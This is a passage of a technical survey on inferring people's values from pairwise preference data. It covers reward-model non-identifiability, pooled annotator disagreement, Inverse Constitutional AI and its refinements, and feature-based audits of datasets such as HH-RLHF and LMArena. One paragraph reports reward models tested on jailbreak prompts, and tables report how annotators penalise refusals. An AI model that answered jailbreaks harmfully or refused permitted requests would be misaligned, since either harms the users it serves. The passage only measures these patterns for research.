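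Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the anti-rational woman, even if that explanation seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Two minus signs add very little to that length, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

Some absurd explanations are likely to be simpler than the true one. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes her perfectly rational and all her mistakes intentional. A realistic account has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are always more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. The measure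 of complexity also depends on the programming language, though a minus sign is short in any ordinary language.

Comparisons also cannot always show which annotators are reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns how much to trust each expert and can reverse the choices of one who is consistently wrong. If nine experts agree and the tenth always disagrees, the data are consistent with either the tenth or the other nine being wrong. The system's initial parameters determine which explanation it reaches.

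Armstrong nevertheless regards the task as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". His post *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and hope to lose to him. We could find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, but only because we already assume a lot about how people in love behave. Armstrong argues that people share many of these assumptions, as when they agree that someone is angry or that drink impairs judgement. A machine that learned these assumptions could use them to infer anyone's values.

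Commenters on the post objected that the assumptions are no easier to identify than the values. Armstrong accepted this but thought that both could be identified by looking at how a mind works as well as at what it does. Two programs that behave identically can represent their goals differently inside. His critics replied that neuroscience cannot yet read goals from a brain. Another objection was that people may agree about what someone values and all be wrong.

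Almost everyone would accept that people giving feedback on chatbots usually choose what they prefer, and this assumption rules out the anti-rational woman. People agree less about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions can therefore establish that the woman likes something about the short, cautious answers, but they help less in deciding whether her fear of medical detail is a value or a bias.

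### When two qualities always occur together

Suppose a user chooses between short, cautious answers and long, bold ones, and picks the short, cautious ones 73% of the time. An investigator wants to estimate one weight for caution and another for brevity. A cautious answer gets the caution weight added to its score, and a short answer gets the brevity weight. The short, cautious answer gets both and the long, bold one gets neither, so their scores differ by the sum of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 1 will predict the 73%.

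| Weights on caution and brevity | Short, cautious answer chosen over long, bold one | Long, cautious answer chosen over short, bold one |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |

The three accounts explain the recorded choices equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not change that. Their predictions differ when a long, cautious answer is compared with a short, bold one, because the difference in score is then the weight on caution minus the weight on brevity. The true weights could also be more extreme. Weights of (3, −2), for someone who values caution highly and dislikes short answers, predict a 73% chance of the choice in the recorded comparisons and a 99% chance of choosing the long, cautious answer over the short, bold one.

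Software will usually return a single pair of weights anyway. Many fitting methods add a small penalty for the sum of the squared weights, which leads to (0.5, 0.5) here. This even split comes from the penalty and is not evidence that the user cares equally about caution and brevity. The split also changes with the units. If the long answers have 200 more words and the investigator measures brevity in hundreds of words, the penalty gives a weight of 0.2 on caution and 0.4 per hundred words on brevity. Brevity then contributes 0.8 of the 1-point difference and appears four times as important as caution, although the user's choices are the same.

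Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but a few exceptions may not be enough to separate their weights. Suppose the user makes 1,000 choices of the usual kind and 10 between a long, cautious answer and a short, bold one, choosing each five times. The margin of error is about 0.14 for the sum of the two weights and about 1.2 for their difference. The investigator knows precisely how much the user likes the combination but still can't distinguish weights of (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5). Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity reflects the same weakness. For weights on features, it depends on the direction that the comparisons cover least, and it falls to zero when two features always coincide in the comparisons but not in later use.

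Other values do not show up in comparisons because they concern the overall pattern of decisions. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give an example with two goods and two recipients. Someone who cares about equality wants each recipient to get one good. If she is asked only who should get the first, she has no reason to choose either, because the fair answer depends on who gets the second. If one recipient is a relative and she also slightly wants to favour her family, her choices show only that wish, and a standard method infers a rule that gives the relative both goods. Flanigan and Si prove that no analysis of such comparisons can recover the weight she puts on equality. The proof assumes that she treats all possibilities for the other decision alike, so someone who remembered the earlier decisions might reveal more. Similarly, a user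 may want a news assistant to quote both main parties about equally often, and no choice between two answers would show this preference.

### Pooling people who disagree

Most datasets combine the choices of many people, often without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the question the annotator was answering.

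In their example, a chatbot helps American students apply to university, and its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content by 1 point, while the remaining 20% have low incomes and prefer the information about the grant by 10 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses other content 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so other content wins 58% of all comparisons. Fitting a single score for each option to all these comparisons puts other content ahead by 0.34 points. But the information about the grant is better for users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

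A population in which everyone prefers other content by 0.34 would produce the same 58%. Everyone in that population slightly prefers other content, while nobody in the first population does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always even rank the options correctly by average value from pooled comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has.

They also show that if people see all pairs equally often, the standard method's fitted scores instead rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO follows the same rule.

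The rule can hide what most people want. Suppose 60% of users like caution and brevity. They rank a short, cautious answer first, a long, cautious one second and a long, bold one last. The other 40% want detail above all and caution after that, so they rank the long, cautious answer first, the long, bold one second and the short one last. If everyone chooses consistently, the chances of beating another option are:

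- long and cautious: 40% against the short answer and 100% against the bold one, an average of 70%;
- short and cautious: 60% against each of the others, an average of 60%;
- long and bold: 40% against the short answer and 0% against the cautious one, an average of 20%.

The long, cautious answer gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of users prefer it to the short one, but only 40% do. An auditor who inferred users' values from these scores would report that users like caution and, other things being equal, longer answers, when most of them prefer shorter ones. If the developers had left out the bold answer, the short one would have scored highest.

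In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged which answer was more helpful for half of the comparisons and which was less harmful for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined one in 25%. The combined model's scores don't match either of the standards the annotators used.

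Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop suggests that the model is missing something, but an investigator still has to find out what.

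Asking the same person a question more than once can show whether people disagree with each other or are just inconsistent. In the Pell Grant example, two randomly chosen users disagree 49% of the time, whether everyone has the same weak preference or the population is divided. When the same user answers twice, she contradicts herself 49% of the time in the first case but only 31% in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement between people.

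Saravanan and colleagues add that an option to abstain can reveal non-attitudes, which repeats alone can't distinguish from weak preferences. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. Combining repeats with an option to abstain is therefore a good use of a small part of an annotation budget, although Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

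*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that finding the average worth of each option requires each user to compare the same pair on the same task several times. The number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required, but existing data don't include even that many. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread across different prompts and models.

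The proof also assumes that η is known and the same for everyone, which brings back the problem of units. If low-income students always choose the information about the grant, they may care about it ten times as much as the other students care about avoiding it, or they may be choosing more carefully. Comparisons alone can't determine how to weigh one person's points against another's, so someone has to decide that before averaging people's scores.

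### What reduces the ambiguity

The easiest remedy is to vary the options. One well-chosen kind of pair can distinguish between explanations that fit a million other comparisons equally well, and later tests of inferred values use the same idea. Varying the setting also helps. *Data for IRL* suggests collecting behaviour from many contexts, because a person who acts on a value in one place and ignores it in another may only be following a social norm in the first. But variety can't determine the zero or the unit of the scores, and it can't rule out the anti-rational woman, who behaves like the rational one in every setting.

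Other kinds of feedback can settle some of what comparisons leave open. Ratings against two different standards show whether either answer was any good, and they can also separate worth from noise, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves for normally distributed noise. Suppose people call an answer acceptable if its worth on the day exceeds 0 and good if it exceeds 1. If they call it acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, its average worth is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If they call it acceptable only 69% of the time and good 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The method requires "acceptable" and "good" to mean the same thing to everyone each time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that known differences in preference strength can also set the unit for measuring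 worth, provided that one unit applies to all the comparisons for a prompt. Written reasons can show directly whether a user preferred an answer for its caution or its brevity.

Signals can also contradict each other. A user may say she wants balanced news but click on stories that provoke outrage. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that an observer could treat either the statement or the behaviour as her true preference, depending on the observer's model of human rationality. Collecting a second signal is still useful, because the contradiction shows that the choice of model matters.

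Some assumptions are therefore unavoidable, and an investigator should state them next to the result. From the woman's original 20 choices, an investigator could report at most the earlier estimate of 2.2 points for caution and brevity together, with the split between them unknown. Even this estimate assumes that she tends to choose what she prefers, that the answers differ only in caution and brevity, and that η is 1.

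## Extracting written principles from comparisons

Written principles can't separate caution from brevity if the two always occur together in the woman's choices, but she can read the principles and rewrite any she disagrees with. Much of the work on extracting such principles builds on Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI).

### The five steps of ICAI

In symbols, the goal that Findeis and colleagues set for a constitution of at most n principles is:

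choose c to maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here c is the constitution, p_o the original choices, and p_M(c) the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm generates many candidates and keeps those that perform well.

1. Generating. For each comparison, a language model sees both answers and the person's choice, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain it. It works from two prompts, one of which presents the chosen answer as a bad one. Findeis and colleagues added this prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering rules.
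2. Clustering. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the rules into k groups.
3. Sampling. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group, which removes most near-duplicates.
4. Testing. A language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
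5. Filtering. The algorithm drops rules that don't help, along with rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

To check the result, Findeis and colleagues give a model the whole constitution and have it choose between answers accordingly.

### A run on six comparisons

Suppose an investigator runs ICAI on six of the woman's comparisons: two about moles, two about a child's fever, one about ibuprofen and one about a rash. Each offers a short, cautious answer and a long, bold one. She picks the short answer five times and the long one once, on a fever question where the long answer lists exact temperatures.

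The model suggests six rules: "recommends seeing a doctor", "suggests calling a pharmacist", "is shorter", "uses fewer words", "gives exact temperatures" and "mentions photographing the mole". Clustering pairs the first two and the next two. After sampling, four rules remain, and testing gives these votes:

| Select the response that… | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
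| recommends seeing a doctor | 5 | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| is shorter | 5 | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| mentions photographing the mole | 1 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| gives exact temperatures | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The filter drops the last rule because it doesn't help. The rule about photographing the mole passes the 10% threshold because it applies to one of the six comparisons, or 17%, but it would fail on the woman's full record of 20, where it would apply to only 5%. If n is 2, the constitution contains the first two rules and reproduces five of the six choices, as either rule would alone. If n is 1, the algorithm has to discard either caution or brevity, with no evidence for which to keep.

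Random sampling can also affect the scores. If the algorithm had picked "suggests calling a pharmacist" from the first group, the testing model might have rated it irrelevant to moles, and caution would have scored lower than brevity.

### How well extracted principles reproduce choices

Findeis and colleagues began with synthetic data built from known rules. Each set had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The rules for the neutral set were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The rules for another set were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third set reversed those preferences. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons judged by people. In each run, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The table shows how often a model reproduced the choices, first when told only to pick the better answer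 and then with the extracted constitution.

| Data | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral rules | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, usual rules | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, reversed rules | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, real labels | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels, 324 training pairs | 34% | 61% |

On synthetic data, the method can recover simple rules that a model wouldn't follow by default, although it was tested on the same 30 pairs the rules were extracted from. On AlpacaEval's real labels, GPT-4o's default choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences, and the constitution made the model slightly less accurate. Findeis and colleagues flipped the labels to create a case where a constitution could improve accuracy.

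The constitution raised GPT-4o's score from 27% to 66%, but reversing the model's original choices would have scored 72%. A model could therefore improve this much by learning only that these annotators prefer bad answers. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may lead a model to reverse its usual choices, even on comparisons that the principles don't cover. The result shows that a constitution can override a model's defaults, but it is weaker evidence that the individual principles are right.

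Not every model can follow such a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% on the flipped labels when given the same constitutions. Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 59% when given the constitution that had performed best in training.

Agreement depends mostly on testing and filtering the rules. When Findeis and colleagues replaced those steps with random selection, agreement fell from 87% to 52% on the neutral synthetic data and from 66% to 41% on the flipped labels.

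On ordinary human data, principles add less. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) ran ICAI on 1,000 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and tested the resulting constitution on 500 others. A model given this constitution reproduced 60.7% of the human choices. Given an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, it still reproduced 56.6%, so most of its agreement with the human choices came from its own judgement.

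Henneking and Beger trace part of the problem to the first step. Later steps only discard rules and never rewrite them, so a rule that is too specific stays that way. One run, for example, produced a rule about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They prompted for more general rules, took the rule nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one, and in a second version generated rules from groups of similar comparisons. The second version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs whose answers had clearly different ratings, but by 0.1 points on the ordinary HH-RLHF pairs.

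ICAI also helped judges recognise the better answer on standard benchmarks. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges given ICAI's principles with judges given none. With the principles, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 81.8% to 84.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 86.3% to 87.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The principles can help an auditor look for bias even when they add little accuracy. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates from 1,000 comparisons, selected by hand those that might indicate bias, and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and applied to 97% of the comparisons in each. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the PRISM choices to which it applied but only 41% in Chatbot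 Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), an open-source toolkit, supports similar audits by measuring which personality traits a feedback dataset encourages.

These principles correlate with annotators' choices but may not explain them. For example, annotators may have liked longer answers because they contained more useful facts, without caring about length. Findeis and colleagues add that a dataset may contain harmful bias even if its constitution has no harmful principle, since the method may never have generated the relevant one.

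### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose the investigator now shows a model the woman's two-line constitution, along with a long, cautious answer and a short, bold one. "Recommends seeing a doctor" favours the first answer, "is shorter" favours the second, and the constitution has no rule for choosing between them.

Clifford and colleagues argue that every constitution of this kind is incomplete in the same way. They separate three roles that ICAI tends to run together:

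- the discoverer proposes principles from the comparisons;
- the annotator applies each principle to each comparison and records a vote for one answer or "not applicable";
- the executor turns the votes, or the text of the constitution, into a final choice.

In ICAI, the executor is usually a language model judge that reads the whole constitution and picks an answer, but doesn't show how it weighed the principles. Other executors follow explicit rules. A majority vote counts each principle equally, while a priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate in training. A decision tree checks each principle's vote one at a time, in an order learned from the data.

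For the woman's constitution, a majority vote ties, and Clifford and colleagues' version would break the tie in favor of whichever answer appears first. A priority vote also ties, because both principles were right five times out of six. A model judge will choose an answer, perhaps the cautious one because it gives more weight to caution in medicine. An investigator who reads that choice as the woman's priority is mistaking the judge's weighting for hers.

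To measure how much the executor matters, Clifford and colleagues ran six language models on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. For each of the 18 combinations, they selected 30 principles and passed them to different executors. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each executor reproduced, using principles from ICAI and from a refined version, ICAI+.

| Executor | ICAI | ICAI+ |
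|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees combined) | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote made the same choice only 73.4% of the time. They would have agreed about 53% of the time if their errors had been independent, so the principles do constrain the outcome. But in more than a quarter of comparisons, the choice depended on who applied the principles.

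The judge was also the most accurate, which Clifford and colleagues attribute partly to its freedom to add its own criteria and ignore weak principles. If they are right, some of the accuracy comes from the judge's preferences rather than the constitution. Henneking and Beger's result with irrelevant principles also suggests this.

A small decision tree can't easily replace the judge either. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to exactly reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 31 principles that is 32,768, far too many to read. A priority vote among the same 31 principles needs only 63, so small trees tend to capture a few dominant principles and miss the combined effect of many weak ones.

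### Measuring a principle's quality

Researchers usually measure a single principle by its coverage, the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those on which it favours the chosen answer. Both are poor guides to how well a whole constitution will perform. Averaged over Clifford and colleagues' full results, the selected ICAI principles covered about 17% of held-out comparisons with 60% accuracy, while ICAI+ principles covered 50% with 62% accuracy. Yet a judge using the whole constitution was only one point more accurate with ICAI+.

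Part of the reason is that principles overlap. Xie and colleagues therefore also measure a principle's contribution, which is how much the constitution's accuracy falls without it. This helps find redundant principles, but it can mislead when features are confounded. In the woman's constitution, removing either caution or brevity doesn't lower accuracy, because the other produces the same votes. Each has a contribution of zero, though together they account for every correct choice.

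Accuracy doesn't identify the right constitution either. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions from the same PRISM data that matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, respectively. Many of DeepSeek's principles concerned relationships and understanding the user's worries, while GPT-4o-mini's included practical advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. An auditor who saw only one of these lists couldn't tell from it that a very different one fit about equally well.

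### When models read the same principle differently

Different annotators can interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether an original ICAI principle applied. When both labelled it as applicable, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured. For ICAI+ principles, agreement on the favoured answer was 73.0%, a figure the paper's introduction mistakenly gives for the original principles.

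When one model applied the same principles twice, it agreed with itself on 80.5% of votes. That inconsistency accounts for most of the 28% disagreement rate, leaving about 8 points for differences between models. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement because it agreed with the others on only 66% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9%, nearly as often as one model agreed with itself. Clifford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in interpretation.

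Unstable votes are a problem for an auditor, whatever the cause. If a model can't apply the principle "uses more specific and professional language" consistently, the principle is too vague to explain anyone's choices.

### Refining principles with ICAI+

ICAI+ changes only how the discoverer works. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons, and in most runs it discards principles that apply to fewer than 2% of those comparisons or are less than 55% accurate. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a model rewrites it using some comparisons where it succeeded and some where it failed. The rewritten principle then goes through the same checks.

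The extracted principles often contain exceptions. One AlpacaEval principle is to prefer concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". For the woman, a rewritten principle might be "recommends seeing a doctor, unless the question has a simple factual answer", if both of her exceptions involved such questions.

With these principles, agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the judge. The majority vote's improvement is the more useful gain, because anyone can check a count of votes. It improved by about 3 points on PRISM and Chatbot Arena and 6 on AlpacaEval.

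The judge's gain, from 64.5% to 65.5%, is less convincing. The gain comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, which had only 128 test pairs. The judge improved there by about 3 points but barely changed on Chatbot Arena and did slightly worse on PRISM. The comparison may also slightly overstate ICAI+'s advantage, because many of the 30 principles selected for the original method covered less than 10% of the training data, and Findeis and colleagues' default filter would have removed them.

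Refinement can also replace one ambiguity with another. One refined principle favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This covers conflicts between completeness and clarity, but the annotator still has to decide what is essential and how much detail is too much. Agreement between models on whether a principle applies fell slightly with ICAI+, from 82.8% to 80.9%.

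### Starting from people's own reasons

All these versions use a model to guess why someone made a choice. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) collects several competing guesses by having a model debate each comparison as different personas. On creative tasks, its principles predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods did. Other work replaces the guesses with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representations into simpler parts. Neither approach uses the annotator's own explanation of the choice.

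*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a plausible guess about why someone preferred an answer is wrong. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. In the other, longer answer, it names the two unfamiliar words and asks for context. An annotator preferred the longer answer, from which a model might infer a preference for detail. But the annotator's written reason was that the first answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

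Grounded constitutional AI draws principles from two sources. Contextual principles come from the reasons annotators gave for particular choices in HelpSteer2, a public dataset. General principles come from statements about how AI should behave, which PRISM participants wrote before talking to any model. These statements help because comparisons reveal little about how much people value politeness or safety when both answers are already polite and safe. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 records and 11.5% of the PRISM statements.

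1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. An embedding model and a clustering method group similar principles. For the PRISM statements, Bell and colleagues use a method designed to keep groups of people with different values represented.
3. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster, where ICAI would pick one at random.
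4. The method scores the summaries and takes half of the constitution from each source.

Contextual principles earn a score for predicting choices:

score = correct votes / (relevant votes + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right both times it applies scores 2/11, or 0.18, while one that is right in 60 of 100 cases scores 60/109, or 0.55. General principles have no choices to predict, so the method favours clusters whose members lie close together, treating similar wording as a rough sign of consensus.

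Bell and colleagues built ten-principle constitutions with their grounded method and with ICAI, then surveyed 101 people. Of the 51 who compared the two complete lists, 41 (80%) personally preferred the grounded one, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three people rated it higher for moral grounding and two rated it lower, which gives the reported 96% when ties are excluded.

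The other 50 participants each rated six principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists. The advantage disappeared in this group, and the ICAI principles averaged slightly higher on all nine questions, though most of the differences could be due to chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. It's hard to object to an ICAI principle such as "Directly answers the user's specific request" on its own, but a list about clarity and detail looks incomplete next to one that forbids false or harmful information.

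The comparison doesn't show that written reasons helped. ICAI used only the HelpSteer2 choices, while the grounded method also used PRISM's statements about how AI should behave. All 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list, so the extra source may explain most of its lead. A fairer test would compare ICAI with the contextual principles alone.

The surveys are also limited as evidence for value inference because they measured whether people approved of the principles, not whether the principles describe the people who gave the feedback. A constitution could win every vote and still misstate what the HelpSteer2 annotators cared about. Bell and colleagues treat their output as candidate principles, which they say the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone uses them to train a model.

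### Choosing the length, the threshold and the executor

The right number of principles depends on how many considerations there are to find, which nobody knows in advance. Findeis and colleagues built a neutral synthetic dataset from three rules, on which agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Allowing more than three principles helped because the method didn't always find the three rules at the first attempt. On real data, Clifford and colleagues found little improvement beyond 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena accuracy fell with longer lists because weak principles began to outvote better ones.

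Xie and colleagues kept about 60 criteria derived from only 70 comparisons and grouped these criteria under five headings. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, grouping raised accuracy on one benchmark from 81.1% to 82.3%. An audit that people will read can reasonably start with 10 to 20 principles and add more only if they improve accuracy on held-out choices. Twenty comparisons from a single user can support at most two or three principles.

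A low coverage threshold lets in principles that look accurate by luck. A principle that is no better than chance and applies to only five comparisons has a 3% chance of getting all five right, so among 400 such candidates, about 12 would have a perfect record. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the principles ICAI selected were about 71% accurate on the training comparisons but only 60% on new ones. For ICAI+, accuracy fell from 66% to 62%.

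A high threshold can exclude important principles that rarely apply. A principle about warning of dangerous drug combinations might apply to 1% of a user's questions and matter more to her than anything about style. It makes sense to keep the 10% default for the main list, put rarer principles that concern serious harm on a separate list, and collect more comparisons where they apply. Coverage also depends on the annotator's instructions. Clifford and colleagues told their models to answer "None" only when a rule truly could not apply, and an instruction to answer "None" more readily would have produced lower coverage from the same principles.

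An auditor should start by applying the principles through a majority vote, because each choice can then be traced to particular principles. If some principles clearly deserve more weight, the auditor can fit the weights from the choices. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) does this for preferences between generated images, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets the weights of less useful criteria to zero. A model judge is better for labelling new data when accuracy matters more than explanation, provided someone also tests it with no principles and with irrelevant ones.

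Trying a second executor takes little extra compute. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, a run of ICAI used about 10,000 model calls to annotate the comparisons and about 1,000 for the judge, while a majority vote needed no further calls. They suggest giving the comparisons on which the executors disagree to people, who can revise the principles. In the woman's case, the investigator could show her a long, cautious answer and a short, bold one, ask which she prefers and why, and add her reply to the constitution as the rule for settling that conflict.

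## Measuring which features of answers drive choices

A constitution is easy to read, but its principles usually begin as a language model's guesses about why people chose the answers they did. Another approach gives each answer a number for each feature and calculates how much more often people choose answers that have the feature. An auditor can then compare the sizes of these effects within or across datasets.

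Researchers who pick features in advance, such as length or politeness, learn only about those features. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead finds features automatically in the answers people compared. *From Weights to Words* starts with reasons that a language model proposes and lets people correct the result.

### Finding features in pairs of answers

The method that Movva and colleagues propose has three steps.

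1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a description of how the two differ, but not one that a person could read. A sparse autoencoder translates it into features. This is a small network that learns a list of 32 features, describes each pair of answers with only about four of them, and has to rebuild the original difference from those four. With so few to use, it tends to learn differences that recur across many pairs. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
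2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A second model sees only that description and judges which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The feature stays on the list if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices.

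The regression has the form

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value for the pair, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. The regression finds the α, β and γ that best fit the recorded choices, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen. The regression includes length because long answers often have more headings and people often choose long answers. If formatted answers win 60% of all comparisons but only 52% of those between answers of equal length, the length term accounts for most of their advantage.

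Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than when its rival does. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the change for headings, lists and bold text is +19 percentage points, so at equal length the more formatted answer wins about 60% of the time and the plainer one about 40%.

The method needs a large dataset, so the woman's 20 comparisons would be far too few. The autoencoder could also merge caution and brevity into one feature, because they always occur together in her record.

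### What a dataset can measure and what people express

The first two steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences without using anyone's choices. These are the features on which paired answers differ often enough for a choice to be informative. If both answers to every question about ibuprofen recommend asking a pharmacist, the dataset can't show whether users want that recommendation, however many of them vote. The third step identifies the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer people chose.

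What a dataset can measure depends on how its answers were produced. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both instructed annotators to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values". Its answers are fairly consistent in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. An investigator who wants to know how people weigh thrift against comfort would learn more from Community Alignment, and could tell this from the answers before paying anyone to label them.

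### How much of people's choices the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. They tested how well the features alone predict people's choices, using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the first answer a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where people chose it than in a random pair where they chose the second. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

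The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across the five datasets with separate figures, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The gap varies a lot between datasets. On LMArena, the AUC was 0.700 for the features and 0.716 for the reward model, so the features capture nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so an auditor who relied on the features would miss most of what predicts the annotators' choices.

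A second test used explanations that annotators in Community Alignment had written for their choices. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features concern things people notice, but weaker evidence that the method gets their preferences right. The judge was instructed to ignore direction, so a feature described as "does not discuss AI" counted as a match even if the annotator had enjoyed the discussion of AI.

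The method also found patterns that inverse constitutional AI missed. Movva and colleagues took each method's top ten features on five datasets and tested whether each feature predicted choices after controlling for length and the method's other features. For their own method, 43 of the 50 did, compared with 28 of 50 for inverse constitutional AI, whose features tend to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics.

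### Opposite views of refusals

The table gives some of the expressed preferences that the method found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
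| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

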